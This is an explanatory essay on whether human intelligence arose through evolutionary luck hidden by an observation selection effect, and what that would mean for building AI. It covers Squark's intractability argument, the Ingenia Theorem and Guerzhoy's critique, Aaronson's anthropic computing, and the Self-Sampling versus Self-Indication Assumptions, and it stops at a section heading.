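# Was human intelligence a lucky accident of evolution, and would AI then have to be copied from humans?

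## What does it mean to say that human intelligence evolved by a selection effect?

Human intelligence is a product of natural selection, which works without foresight. Since the 1970s, some computer scientists and philosophers have argued that if a blind process could produce human minds, engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce artificial intelligence (AI) to match, and much faster. This is the *evolutionary argument*. The main objection is that the evidence is biased. Only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence arose, so anyone who asks will find that it arose on their own planet, even if it arises on almost no planets. One writer has gone further and proposed that evolution on Earth succeeded through luck that nobody could count on repeating. Engineers would then have to copy humans to build a machine with human-level intelligence, and might struggle to improve on the copy.

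### The evolutionary argument

The roboticist Moravec (1976) made this argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. With fixed resources, the time it takes to find the best arrangement of parts grows exponentially with the number of parts. Evolution and industry both get around this by building small assemblies first and then combining them into larger ones, as molecules combined into cells and cells into organs. Because the two processes face the same limits, Moravec reasoned, anything found in nature cannot be impossibly hard for people to design. He compared this to flight, noting that birds, bats and insects showed heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it, and that aircraft far surpassed them within a few decades of the first successes. He estimated that the computers of the day were up to a million times too slow to match the human nervous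 system, and thought that electronics could close the gap in ten years.

The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did this, then people can produce AI, and before long.

Chalmers concludes that people will produce AI before long, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops them. He uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries, a far more cautious timetable than Moravec's. He supports the second premise by arguing that evolution needed no prior intelligence, whereas people have some and so should in principle succeed much sooner.

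Chalmers saw several ways to resist the argument. Someone might hold that evolution had help from a superior intelligence, that it went through a history too complex to duplicate, or that it needed an enormous amount of luck. In response, he added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Anyone who believes evolution needed extraordinary luck must then deny the first premise, which Chalmers still found plausible. The revision makes the logic cleaner, but it also changes what the first premise asserts. The premise now includes a claim about probabilities, that humans evolved *without needing extraordinary luck*. Fossils and genes give ample evidence that humans evolved, but evidence of common descent does not establish this further claim.

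### Two versions and the premise they share

Neither Moravec's rule nor Chalmers's premises specify how engineers would go about the work. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, therefore separated two versions of the argument, which rest on different claims about engineering. They call one the *argument from problem difficulty*. In outline it runs:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
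2. If it did, then producing human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. If the task was non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers to build a machine with human-level intelligence.
4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before too long.

Here evolution is a gauge of how hard the problem is. The underlying claim is that some possible algorithms give human-level intelligence on affordable hardware, and that a search can find them without too much trouble. How hard the search would be depends on facts that nobody knows, such as whether small changes to a mediocre design tend to bring small gains, so that a search can improve it step by step, or whether good designs are far apart with nothing useful in between.

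Shulman and Bostrom accept the first premise and are willing to grant the fourth. The third is more delicate because it rests on optimism about human ingenuity, and the evidence for that optimism has to come from somewhere other than evolution. But the appeal to evolution adds nothing for someone so optimistic that they would expect engineers to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution.

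The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* keeps the first two premises but replaces the appeal to ingenuity with a premise about genetic algorithms, which are programs that generate many candidate solutions, keep the better ones, vary them and repeat. If engineers could run such programs on a human timescale with as much cumulative selection as went into the human lineage, they could expect comparable results without understanding intelligence. This version usefully turns a vague question about difficulty into a quantity that one can try to estimate, though Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the computation would become feasible.

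Both versions depend on the premise that producing human intelligence was not hard for evolution. If human intelligence was an extreme fluke, the argument from problem difficulty loses its evidence, because the existence of human intelligence no longer suggests that a search can find the design. The argument from evolutionary algorithms still offers a method, but an engineer who simulated the whole history of life on one planet would almost certainly end up with no human-level intelligence, and would have to repeat the simulation for an immense number of planets to get one success.

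The premise still needs a defence, even though evolution produced human intelligence on what may have been its only attempt. If that attempt had failed, no one would have been here to observe the failure.

### The observation selection effect

Suppose an airline wants to know how often traffic makes people miss their flights, and has the cabin crew hand out a questionnaire after take-off. One question is whether the passenger caught the flight. Everyone on board ticks yes, and would do so whether one ticket holder in a hundred had missed the plane or ninety-nine had. The answers are true, but the airline can't learn anything about the traffic from them, because the people who missed the flight never received the form.

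This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias in evidence that arises because only situations containing observers can be observed. Shulman and Bostrom set out two hypotheses to show how it bears on evolution.

If *Non-hard Intelligence* is true, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to brains with human-level intelligence. Simple algorithms for intelligence would be plentiful and easy to discover, and human-level intelligence would evolve on most planets that have life.

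Under the *Hard Intelligence* hypothesis, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to human-level performance. Evolution would need extraordinary luck to find a design, and would do so on only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life.

These hypotheses could hardly differ more, yet the inhabitants of every planet where a civilisation has evolved would make the same discovery under either: evolution produced their ancestors. Write E for the observation "intelligence evolved on our planet". If E is certain for any evolved observer whichever hypothesis is true, then

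P(E | Hard) = P(E | Non-hard) = 1.

By Bayes's rule, an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses only to the extent that one makes it more likely than the other does. Here both hypotheses make the observation equally likely, so the odds don't change. Someone who gave Hard Intelligence a 10% chance before considering the bare fact that humans evolved should still give it 10% afterwards.

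That calculation treats observers as the airline treats its completed forms. A passenger might object that she learned something by reaching the gate, since she could have been left behind. It is unsettled whether one's own existence counts as evidence in this way. The two competing principles, the Self-Sampling Assumption and the Self-Indication Assumption, lead to very different conclusions about Hard Intelligence.

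The calculation also requires that observers exist somewhere even if Hard Intelligence is true, which depends on the size of the universe. Suppose, for illustration, that the universe has 10^24 life-bearing planets. If the odds of intelligence evolving on each are 1 in 10^1000, the chance that it evolves on even one is about 1 in 10^976. The existence of any observers would then be powerful evidence against Hard Intelligence. Intelligence evolving somewhere would be unsurprising only if the number of life-bearing planets approached or exceeded 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom note that some cosmological theories describe a world that is infinite, or so large and varied that every possible observation occurs somewhere. The extreme form of the objection holds only if a theory of that kind is true.

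The selection effect also doesn't hide all the evidence. It guarantees that observers will find themselves in the evolutionary record, along with whatever steps their own evolution required, but not that intelligence of any kind evolved in other lineages, or that it evolved early or late in the planet's life. Moravec (1978) already used evidence of this sort in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*. Moderate intelligence has evolved independently several times, and he inferred that it "does not require improbable leaps". That inference has other weaknesses, but the selection effect does not defeat it as it defeats an argument from human existence alone.

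### Explaining intelligence and showing that it can be built

An *anthropic explanation* makes an improbable event unsurprising by pointing out that it happens somewhere in a large universe, and that only there is anyone present to notice it. This can be a perfectly good explanation. If enough people buy lottery tickets, someone will win, and the win needs no further explanation. But it gives the next buyer no reason to expect a prize. An engineer who wants to build an intelligent machine is in the next buyer's position. The engineer needs to know how often a search with limited resources succeeds, and we can't infer that from a success that had to happen for anyone to be there to notice it.

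The observation selection effect does not show that intelligence is hard to evolve, either. In the calculation above, the evidence left the odds unchanged, so it supported neither Hard Intelligence nor Non-hard Intelligence. Anyone who believes that evolution was extremely lucky needs some other reason to believe it.

Luck in human evolution need not make AI hard to engineer. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the selection effect might conceal improbable events almost anywhere in human history and prehistory, including the origin of life, the first complex cells, the first nervous systems and even the layout of the Solar System. Many of these have no bearing on computer science. Machines run on electricity, for example, so their designers do not have to reinvent the chemistry that cells use to obtain energy, however long it took to evolve. Intelligent life could therefore be very rare in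 the universe even if algorithms for intelligence are common. The claim within Hard Intelligence that would matter to engineers is that the algorithms themselves are rare and no gradual path leads to them.

### The argument in five steps

*Computation complexity of AGI design*, a LessWrong forum post by a writer using the name Squark, offers a reason to believe that. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, a term with no agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses it for systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people across a wide range of domains. Squark uses it more abstractly, for the ability to efficiently solve the average problem from a very broad mathematical class, and treats this ability as a matter of degree. A system might therefore do most paid work without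 coming close to being a universal problem-solver.

The argument has five steps:

1. Finding a design for general intelligence is computationally intractable. No search with realistic resources has a fair chance of success.
2. Evolution, whose resources were limited too, came upon a design by extreme luck. In a vast or infinite universe this is bound to happen somewhere, and only there does anyone notice.
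3. So the existence of humans does not show that engineers can find a design.
4. So engineers must copy the human solution.
5. So progress beyond human ability is bounded or slow.

Squark supports step 1 with analogies to problems that computer scientists believe no efficient method can solve. Squark gives the conclusion a "significant probability" and concedes that a definite answer would take much more work. The claim is only about designing human-level intelligence. When a reader pointed out in the discussion under *Computation complexity of AGI design* that such intelligence is plainly possible, since humans have it, Squark replied that the impossible thing was "designing it from scratch".

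Squark infers the luck in step 2 from step 1, not from the evolutionary record. If the search is intractable, a process with bounded resources should have failed, yet evolution succeeded, and an anthropic explanation seemed to Squark the only one left. Evidence from biology could therefore undermine the argument. If evolution reached human intelligence without extreme luck, then a search with limited resources can succeed, and step 1 is false. Squark accepts that the explanation yields predictions about when the lucky event should have happened, and tries to reconcile them with the history of life. In a note to the post, Squark calls its handling of anthropic reasoning "unforgivably oversimplified". After reading Shulman and Bostrom's paper, Squark still expected superhuman intelligence to come from a human starting point, but on the basis of a different theory of how observers should reason,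 and without having worked out the analysis in the post.

The first three steps fit together reasonably well. If finding a design is intractable and evolution was merely lucky, the existence of humans gives engineers little encouragement. Steps 4 and 5 both begin with "so", but they rely more on unstated assumptions.

### What copying humans would involve

*De novo AI* is AI that engineers design without copying anything from humans. Its opposite is AI built on a *human template*, which can be the brain's wiring, the brain's design principles, or the text and behaviour that humans produce. To copy the wiring, engineers might scan a brain and simulate it neuron by neuron, which is called brain emulation. To copy the design principles, they might learn from neuroscience how some part of the brain works and write a program that works the same way. Developers of large language models use the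 third kind of template when they train a system on enormous amounts of human writing.

Squark's post considers only the brain as a template. It proposes reverse-engineering the brain, then either modifying the result or extracting the part that is too hard to invent and writing the rest from scratch. Chalmers lists more routes to AI: brain emulation, artificial evolution, direct programming, and machine learning, in which a simple initial system becomes intelligent through exposure to the right environment. Emulation copies a human template, and machine learning does too if its environment consists of human products.

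Step 4 therefore needs at least two premises that the earlier steps do not provide. The first is that building intelligence from scratch is intractable by every route, including learning and artificial evolution as well as deliberate design by programmers. The second is that copying is feasible where designing is not. Another reader in the same discussion made a fair argument for the second premise: even if the human brain evolved by a fluke, it grows anew in every child from a few tens of thousands of genes, and a process that happens regularly can be studied. But this also leaves it uncertain how much engineers would have to copy. If the decisive information is in a modest set of genes or principles, or can be recovered from what people write, then "copying the human solution" might require far less than a map of a whole brain, and the step would constrain AI much less than it seems to.

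Step 5 bears on what happens once machines reach human level. A *fast takeoff* is a rise from roughly human-level AI to far greater ability within days to months, usually because AI systems improve AI systems. The reasoning goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more capable successor. Chalmers divides the process into two stages, first from human-level AI to AI more intelligent than any human, then to AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He conservatively allows decades for each stage, and remarks that some would suggest days for the second.

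Chalmers bases the first of these moves on how the original AI was made. If engineers used what he calls an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems, then something better should follow soon. Programs and learning algorithms are usually extendible in this sense. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible, because past a certain point simulating a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent. Chalmers also considers whether humans might happen to be able to create intelligence only up to their own level, and finds this not very plausible in advance. Squark's argument, if sound, would explain why engineers would stall at the human level, since they would have no template for anything beyond it.

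Even so, engineers might be able to improve a design copied from humans. Squark divides the human mind into a hard component, which no feasible search could improve, and an easy component, which natural selection could refine in the ordinary way. Engineers could keep refining the easy component, and Squark thinks there is probably plenty of room to do so. An argument for a low ceiling on machine intelligence would also have to assume that the hard component limits overall performance, which Squark does not claim in the post. An argument that AI would approach that ceiling slowly would need a further premise about the pace of progress. Chalmers observes that emulated brains running on faster hardware, or working together in large clusters, might develop superhuman AI much sooner than people could without them.

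## Could finding a design for general intelligence be computationally out of reach?

The first step of Squark's argument is that finding a design for general intelligence is intractable. This claim relies on ideas from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Squark offered analogies rather than a proof. In 2024, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists published what they presented as a proof of a related claim about machines that learn from human behaviour.

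### Problems that are easy to check but hard to solve

An accountant receives a payment of £930 with no reference and has to work out which of five unpaid invoices it covers. The invoices are for £110, £240, £290, £370 and £450. Each one is either part of the payment or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations, one of which adds up to £930 (110 + 370 + 450). Each extra invoice doubles the number of combinations. A computer that tests a billion combinations a second would take about a second for 30 invoices, more than 36 years for 60, and 39 billion years for 90, which is nearly three times the age of the universe. Yet checking a proposed answer is quick however long the list, because the accountant only has to add up the amounts.

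The class *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that some method can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. The class *NP* contains the problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find, but nobody has proved it.

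A problem is *NP-complete* if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time. The invoice problem, which computer scientists call subset sum, is NP-complete. So is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. An efficient method for any one of these problems would give an efficient method for them all. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as these, whether or not it belongs to NP. When researchers call an NP-hard problem intractable, they are assuming P ≠ NP or something slightly stronger.

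### Squark's analogies

In *Computation complexity of AGI design*, Squark starts from the fact that an efficient method for solving any one NP-complete problem could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently. Squark suspects that mathematics rules out methods that are "too good to be true" in this way. General intelligence looks like another such method, a "magic wand" that its owner could use on every problem. A reader objected that humans are not magic wands, so a machine with human-level intelligence need not be one either. Squark replied that intelligence comes in degrees and that the computation needed to produce it rises very fast with the degree. The reply may be right, but it leaves open how much computation the human level requires.

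Squark also points to *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method of prediction. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts whatever the weighted programs predict. No computer can carry this out, partly because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever finish. Cutting off each program after T steps makes the method possible, but running every candidate then takes around T × 2^T steps, which is already more than 10^32 for T = 100. Squark is interested in the link to NP because, under certain assumptions, a good approximation would become feasible if an imaginary device could solve NP-complete problems without using any computing time. Squark reasons that people are good at finding patterns, which is close to what Solomonoff induction does. Readers replied that existing machine learning methods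 find accurate patterns without doing anything like Solomonoff induction.

The remaining analogy concerns *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about things that follow from what you already know. A mathematician knows everything needed to work out the 10^30th digit of pi, but still has to guess what it is. Squark thinks that general intelligence must make such guesses well and sees a connection with P versus NP, but doesn't explain it. One well-known connection is that deciding whether a statement has a proof below a given length, in a standard formal system, is an NP-complete problem.

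Squark turns these hints into a claim by treating AI design as an optimisation problem. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that scores a program by its average performance across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Squark devised a variant of it. Given such a measure, designing AI means searching for a program with a high score. There are 2^n strings of n bits, and Squark conjectures that finding the best program of length n takes a number of steps exponential in n.

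### Levin-Kolmogorov complexity

A second conjecture is that more intelligent programs have higher *Levin-Kolmogorov complexity*. For a string of symbols x, such as the code of a program, this is the smallest value of

L(p) + log T(p)

over all programs p that output x, where L(p) is the length of p in bits and T(p) is the number of steps p takes to run. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short program prints them quickly. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program does much better than one that contains the whole sequence.

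The logarithm makes complexity reflect how long a blind search would take. Suppose someone can recognise x but has no idea where to look for it. A method devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin runs all programs side by side and gives shorter ones a larger share of the time. It reaches x after roughly 2^L(p) × T(p) steps, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is L(p) + log T(p). Each extra bit of complexity therefore doubles the search, just as each extra invoice does. If the simplest program with human-level intelligence had a complexity of 1,000 bits, this search would take about 10^301 steps.

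Under this measure, the conjecture is closely tied to how likely evolution is to produce human-level intelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that a fairly short program could simulate the history of life on one planet in 10^50 steps. If evolution reliably produces human-level intelligence, the program would reliably output a design for it, and its running time would add only about 166 bits to its length. The design's complexity would then be low, and the conjecture would be false. If evolution succeeds on only 1 planet in 10^1000, the program must either simulate about that many planets or contain extra data that picks out a successful one. Either way, this adds about 3,300 bits to the complexity, equivalent to about 400 characters of plain text.

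The conjecture therefore implies that evolution was lucky. But evolution could have been lucky even if the conjecture is false, since some other short program might find a design that evolution almost never finds. Squark needs support for the conjecture from outside biology, and the analogies are the only support offered.

One reader of the post objected that the logarithm makes search time count for almost nothing in the measure. A search lasting 2^100 years adds only about 160 bits, while writing down a large search problem can take several kilobytes, or tens of thousands of bits. The reader suggested adding the running time instead of its logarithm, and also described a loophole. A short program could output code that first carries out the whole search for an intelligent program and then runs what it finds. That code would count as an intelligent design with very low complexity. Squark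 replied that the measure of intelligence takes computing time into account, so a system that took that long to start would score badly.

The wider complaint has some merit. Taking the logarithm of the number of steps suits a blind search, but it makes the measure a poor guide to which computations are feasible. Computations of 10^25 and 10^50 steps differ by only 83 bits on this measure, and nobody can estimate the length of an intelligent program to within 83 bits.

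Engineers don't search blindly, either. The code of a spreadsheet program runs to millions of bits, and nobody would find it by trying programs at random. People can write one because they start from what they know about arithmetic and screens, and can test and correct one part at a time. High complexity would stop engineers only if they couldn't work on intelligence in a similar way. The difficulty also depends on how many designs would work. Another reader observed that random sequences have the highest possible complexity of the ordinary kind, which counts only program length, yet anyone can produce one by tossing a coin. Squark explained that the post meant Levin's version, but the observation applies to that version too. Even if every intelligent program were complex, a random search would succeed if there were enough of them.

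### Hard in general and hard in practice

The accountant's computer can solve the 90-invoice problem in a fraction of a second, rather than 39 billion years, if the payment is below £10,000, or a million pence. It can take the invoices one at a time and record every total it can reach so far, ignoring any that exceed the payment. The record never holds more than a million totals, so 90 invoices require at most about 90 million additions. The problem is still NP-complete, because this method becomes impractically slow when the amounts run to dozens of digits. An NP-completeness result is about the hardest cases as problems grow without limit, and the particular case someone needs to solve may be small and easy.

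The first commenter on Squark's post warned against confusing the two. Squark agreed, and conceded that the computation needed to design AI could grow exponentially while human-level AI remained feasible with available resources. This concession matters because human-level intelligence is a single target of fixed size. We can't infer whether it is within reach from the growth rate alone, without actual numbers, which Squark does not supply.

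Engineers also don't need the best possible design, only a program that is intelligent enough, and for many NP-hard problems they can find near-perfect answers with little computation. One example is the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by Gwern, reports that researchers have solved cases of up to 85,900 cities exactly, and that by 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Squark accepted that proving it is hard to find the best program would not settle whether designing AI is feasible, but said it would still be some evidence that it isn't.

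Accepting an approximate answer does not always make a problem easier. If a formula consists of clauses with three different variables each, a random choice of true and false satisfies seven-eighths of the clauses on average. The computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any fixed improvement on seven-eighths is NP-hard, even for formulas where some choice satisfies every clause. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Complexity no bar to AI* defended complexity theory as a decent guide to difficulty, especially if one looks at average cases and approximate answers, but added that if complexity really ruled out general intelligence, humans would not have it. Squark's anthropic explanation is meant to block that inference.

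Readers asked why general intelligence should be different from other tasks that are hard in general, such as chess, at which programs already did well. Squark answered that such programs are narrow, since they find no patterns outside their own field and can't take on an arbitrary problem. On this account, the barrier is generality, and the discussion turned to what it requires.

One commenter objected that a definition of intelligence that averages over all simple environments would include the task of predicting encrypted data. A good cipher is a short program that runs quickly, so its output counts as simple on Levin's measure, but no feasible system could predict that output without the key, since doing so would amount to breaking the cipher. The commenter concluded that the definition was at fault. Squark compared the definition to an exam, in which a question that no candidate can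 answer lowers nobody's rank. This is a fair defence of the definition as a way of ranking programs, but it gives little support to the conjecture. A program could then match humans by answering the questions that humans can answer, and the impossible questions would be no evidence of how hard that program is to find.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argues that if P ≠ NP, the limit on solving NP-complete problems efficiently plausibly applies to brains as well as to electronic computers. Machines would not have to solve those problems to outdo people. They would only need imperfect rules of thumb that work better than the ones people inherited from evolution. Squark's considered position seems to be that the human rules are so idiosyncratic that nobody could practically invent them without copying them from a brain. That could be true, but it is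 a claim about how brains happen to work, and NP-completeness doesn't support it.

### A proof about learning from human behaviour

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that building systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable. They do not dispute that cognition is a form of computation, and they allow that the computations in a human mind may all be efficient. The difficulty, they argue, lies in finding the right program.

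They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of situations and the behaviours that people show in them. The data contain no errors. She may use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet, and a suitable program certainly exists. Each situation s is a string of n bits. Out of a fixed set B of possible behaviours, some subset B_s is human-like in that situation. Her task, which van Rooij and colleagues call *AI-by-Learning*, is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, such that

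Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a randomly drawn situation. On the right, |B_s| / |B| is the success rate of pure guessing, and ε(n) is a small margin. The margin may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in every situation, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. With n = 1,000 and a margin of 1/n, the program would have to succeed 1.1% of the time. Dr. Ingenia may fail to find such a program on some attempts, as long as the probability of finding one also does not shrink too fast.

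The *Ingenia Theorem* states that AI-by-Learning is intractable. The proof is by reduction, meaning that it shows a solution to AI-by-Learning would also solve a problem already known to be hard, called *Perfect-vs-Chance*. The input to that problem is a size limit k and a set of examples, each pairing a string of n bits with a single bit. One of two things is guaranteed to be true: either an efficient program of size at most k predicts the single bit perfectly, or no program of that size does appreciably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which. Although the two cases are very different, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is intractable.

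If some fast method M solved AI-by-Learning, you could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly too. You would treat the strings as situations and the single bits as behaviours, and set K equal to k. You would then run M on the examples, test the program it produces on fresh examples, repeat this a reasonable number of times and keep the best program. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect predictor must exist, since in the other case no program within the size limit could do so. If it does not, there is almost certainly no perfect predictor, because if there were one, M would probably have found something better than chance. But Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, so M cannot exist.

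Van Rooij and colleagues write that any system engineers build within the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one of its coherent capacities. They call such systems "decoys", which seem human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. They also reject modelling the mind one capacity at a time, because a tractable way to build the parts and join them would be a tractable way to build the whole.

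### Which distribution?

D is the distribution of human behaviour in the imagined scenario, but the proof lets it be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, identifies this switch as the central flaw. The proof shows that no method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists have known in outline since the 1980s. It does not show that human behaviour is a distribution that no method can learn.

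Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs. Every line of the proof still goes through, so it would follow that no computer can feasibly learn to classify those photographs. But computers learned to do it more than a decade ago. Guerzhoy then adds a much simpler task to rule out the reply that ImageNet was an intractable problem that engineers happened to solve. By the same reasoning, it would be intractable to learn to sort images by whether their average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

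Human behaviour is highly structured. Someone choosing a chess move nearly always chooses a legal one, and someone writing English seldom produces strings that break every rule of grammar. A learning system can have an *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others, that suits this structure. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a bias suited to natural images. No bias is better than any other for an arbitrary distribution, so a proof about arbitrary distributions can't account for the advantage of a well-suited bias.

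The same switch undermines the claim that Dr. Ingenia's ideal conditions mean the theorem sets a lower limit on how hard the real task is. Van Rooij and colleagues made her task easier by giving her perfect data and a very low standard of success, but they also made it harder by requiring her method to work on distributions that no human could have produced. Nobody has shown which change matters more.

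The proof might still work if human behaviour includes some of the unlearnable cases. People can carry out complicated procedures with pen and paper, which could include ciphers. Guerzhoy replies that the learning problem may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps people write down. If people leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a code, a system that fails to predict the result is no less human-like, since another human could not predict it either. Repairing the proof would require identifying a part of human behaviour that is both unlearnable and worth learning.

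Guerzhoy's criticism appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. The objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands, but it leaves the underlying question open. Guerzhoy acknowledges that nobody has shown human behaviour to be learnable either. A report by Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch online journal, gives a more modest version of the theorem, in which learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Engineers always make such assumptions, and they can find out whether theirs are good enough only by trying them.

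Their results have sometimes surprised sceptics. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, notes that the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that no system trained purely on text could complete the prompt "Three plus five equals". The language model GPT-3 could do it the same year. Guerzhoy allows that such systems may still reach a limit. The example shows that intuitions about what a task requires can be a poor guide to whether a machine can learn it.

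### Would copying be any easier?

Squark concludes from intractability that engineers must copy humans. The Ingenia Theorem would not support that conclusion well, because Dr. Ingenia fits a program to examples of human behaviour. She is already working from a human template rather than designing a mind from scratch. If the theorem had the consequences that van Rooij and colleagues claim, it would rule out one way of copying humans, but it would not prove that designing AI without human data is difficult.

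Other complexity results concern the study of the mind. Against Professional Philosophy's *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025) summarises eight theorems by Patricia Rich and colleagues about inferring, from observed data, which function a mind computes or which algorithm it uses. If the explanation can be any length, no computer can solve these problems in general. If its length is limited, they are NP-hard, even if the mind under study works efficiently. Ozkirli (2025) argues in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping* that similar barriers may explain why neuroscientists have found so few robust links between brain measurements and behaviour.

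Taken at face value, these results threaten any plan to learn the brain's design principles and rewrite them as a program, which is one of Squark's proposals. They matter less for brain emulation, since someone could copy the wiring neuron by neuron without inferring what algorithm it implements. But it would be inconsistent to take these results at face value and dismiss the Ingenia Theorem, because both are general results about hard cases, and the brain may be much easier than the hardest case. Squark's argument requires computational complexity to be an obstacle to designing a mind but not to copying one, and no result so far shows this.

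### Anthropic computing

If designing intelligence were intractable, evolution's success would resemble what Aaronson called *anthropic computing* in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), a survey of ways in which physics might help to solve such problems. Suppose again that there are 90 invoices, with amounts too large for the shortcut, and that exactly one combination gives the right total. An experimenter tosses a coin for each invoice to decide whether to include it, then adds up the chosen amounts. If the total is wrong, a machine ensures that the experimenter ceases to exist. The chance of picking the right combination is 1 in 2^90, but any experimenter who still exists to look at the answer will find that it is correct, after only 90 tosses and one sum.

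If no combination were correct, nobody would survive to report it. Aaronson therefore adds a second, far less likely way to survive. Before guessing, the experimenter tosses the coin another 180 times. If every toss comes up heads, the experimenter makes no guess and the machine does nothing. When a correct combination exists, nearly all survivors have found it, because a correct guess, at 1 in 2^90, is far more likely than 180 heads, at 1 in 2^180. When none exists, the only survivors are those who saw 180 heads, and they can conclude that the payment matches no set of invoices. Conditional on survival, the procedure solves an NP-complete problem quickly and almost without error.

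The procedure doesn't reduce the work required. It only ensures that nobody observes the failures, and it succeeds somewhere only if there are enough experimenters, or enough copies of one experimenter in a large enough universe. In Squark's account, planets with life correspond to the experimenters, but nothing has to destroy the observers where an attempt fails, because no observers come into existence there.

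Engineers can study and copy a brain that arose by luck, just as a survivor of Aaronson's experiment can write down the winning combination and use it again. But they can't use the same method to design a better brain, because their existence doesn't depend on whether their search succeeds.

Guerzhoy starts from three assumptions: the Earth is a physical system, a physical process on it produced creatures with human-level language, and producing such creatures is intractable if P ≠ NP. If all three hold, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place on Earth, perhaps concealed by an observation selection effect. Guerzhoy finds it much easier to doubt that P ≠ NP, an unusual but respectable position among computer scientists, than to accept such a coincidence.

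A simpler response is to drop the assumption that the task was intractable. Evolution only had to find one of possibly many workable designs in a world full of regularities, rather than solve every problem of some general type, and that could have been easy even if P ≠ NP. The coincidence may also be easier to believe than Guerzhoy suggests if the universe is large enough.

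## Does our existence tell us whether intelligence was easy to evolve?

How believable such a coincidence is depends partly on what people can infer from their own existence. The observation selection effect suggests that they can infer nothing about how easily intelligence evolves, and Sandberg takes the same view in his lecture notes, *Observer selection effects*. But that answer relies on a particular rule for reasoning about one's own place in the world, and a rival rule gives the opposite answer.

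### Two rules and a coin toss

The *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the actual observers in your *reference class*, which might be all humans, all intelligent beings, or some other group that includes you. The *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA) is the rule that, other things equal, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

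Philosophers usually combine SIA with SSA, and "SIA" here means the combination. To apply it, you start with the ordinary probability of each hypothesis, multiply it by the number of observers who would be in a situation you can't distinguish from your own if that hypothesis were true, and rescale the results so they add up to 1.

Shulman and Bostrom compare the rules using a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, but you can't see your room number or contact anyone else. How likely is heads?

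Under SSA, the probability of heads is initially 1/2. Everyone in the reference class is in your position whichever way the coin landed, so being in that position is no evidence about the coin. You then learn that your room is one of the first ten, which was certain if the coin landed heads but had a probability of only 10/1,000 if it landed tails. This is 100 times more likely under heads, so the probability of heads rises to 100/101.

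Under SIA, you weight each outcome by the number of people who would exist. Heads gets a weight of 1/2 × 10 = 5 and tails gets 1/2 × 1,000 = 500, so the probability of heads is 5/505, or 1/101. Once you learn that your room is one of the first ten, only ten people could be in your position on either outcome. The weights are now equal, so the probability of heads is 1/2.

| Probability of heads | Before you know your room | After you learn it is one of the first ten |
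|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Under both rules, learning your room number favours heads by 100 to 1. The rules differ on what you should believe before you learn it, and so on whether your existence alone is evidence.

### Hard and Non-hard Intelligence

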